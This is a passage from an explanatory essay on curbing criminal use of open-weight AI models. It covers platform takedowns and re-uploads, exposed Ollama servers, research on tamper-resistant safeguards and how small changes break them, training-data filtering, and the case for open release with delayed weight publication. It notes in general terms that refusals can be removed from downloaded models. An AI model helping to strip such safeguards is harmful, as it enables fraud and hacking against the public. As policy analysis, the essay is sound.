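Sites such as Hugging Face could remove models that their makers advertise for crime, or require people to identify themselves before downloading certain models. Removing a model can't affect existing copies, but it makes the model harder to find. The closure of the Hack Forums booter section gives some reason to think this can put off casual buyers.

Determined users can move the files to another site. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them re-uploaded to Hugging Face. People can also distribute models without a well-known sharing site. Rapid7's scan found 1,721 open Ollama servers with models loaded through free tunnels or throwaway storage sites.

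A rule against all uncensored models would catch many lawful users, including novelists who write about violence and security staff who analyse malware. It would also be hard to define, because anyone can remove the refusals from an ordinary model after downloading it. A narrower rule against models advertised for fraud or malware would burden fewer people. Sellers could get around it by changing the description, but buyers would then have more trouble recognising the product.

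### Safeguards that survive a download

Developers could make the refusals harder to remove. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues trained models to withstand attempts to remove their safeguards by retraining. Qi and colleagues later found that small changes to the tests could make such protections fail. A safeguard on a downloaded model has to withstand every method its users try, for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

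Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out material on biological threats, which didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The finished models resisted further training on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

This approach works better against biological weapons than against fraud. A developer can remove specialised texts about viruses, but fraud uses ordinary skills that offices rely on, such as writing a polite email about an unpaid invoice. For hacking, the developer would have to remove knowledge that defenders also need. Filtering might make long intrusions harder, but an attacker could supply the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine or giving it technical documents.

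### The case for open release

Restricting open-weight models would also remove benefits that commercial models can't easily replace. AISI lists private hosting, adapting a model to a particular task, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research. A hospital, for example, can analyse patient records on its own computers without sending them to an outside company. SentinelOne, despite its concern about exposed servers, also accepts that open weights allow research and flexibility that hosted services can't match. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models instead of restricting them immediately.

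The gap was longer then and the models were much weaker, so that recommendation should be reconsidered. But national rules would have limited reach, because Chinese companies develop the leading open-weight models and people elsewhere already have copies. A ban in Britain or the United States could deprive local hospitals and researchers of a model that criminals would still download from abroad.

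A short delay before publishing the weights might be a reasonable compromise. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. In a month like that, a developer could test the model for dangerous abilities and let software makers use it to find and patch flaws. The developer could also still ban people who misused the hosted version. Researchers and businesses that need their own copy would have to wait, and the delay would achieve less if a competitor had already published an equally capable model.
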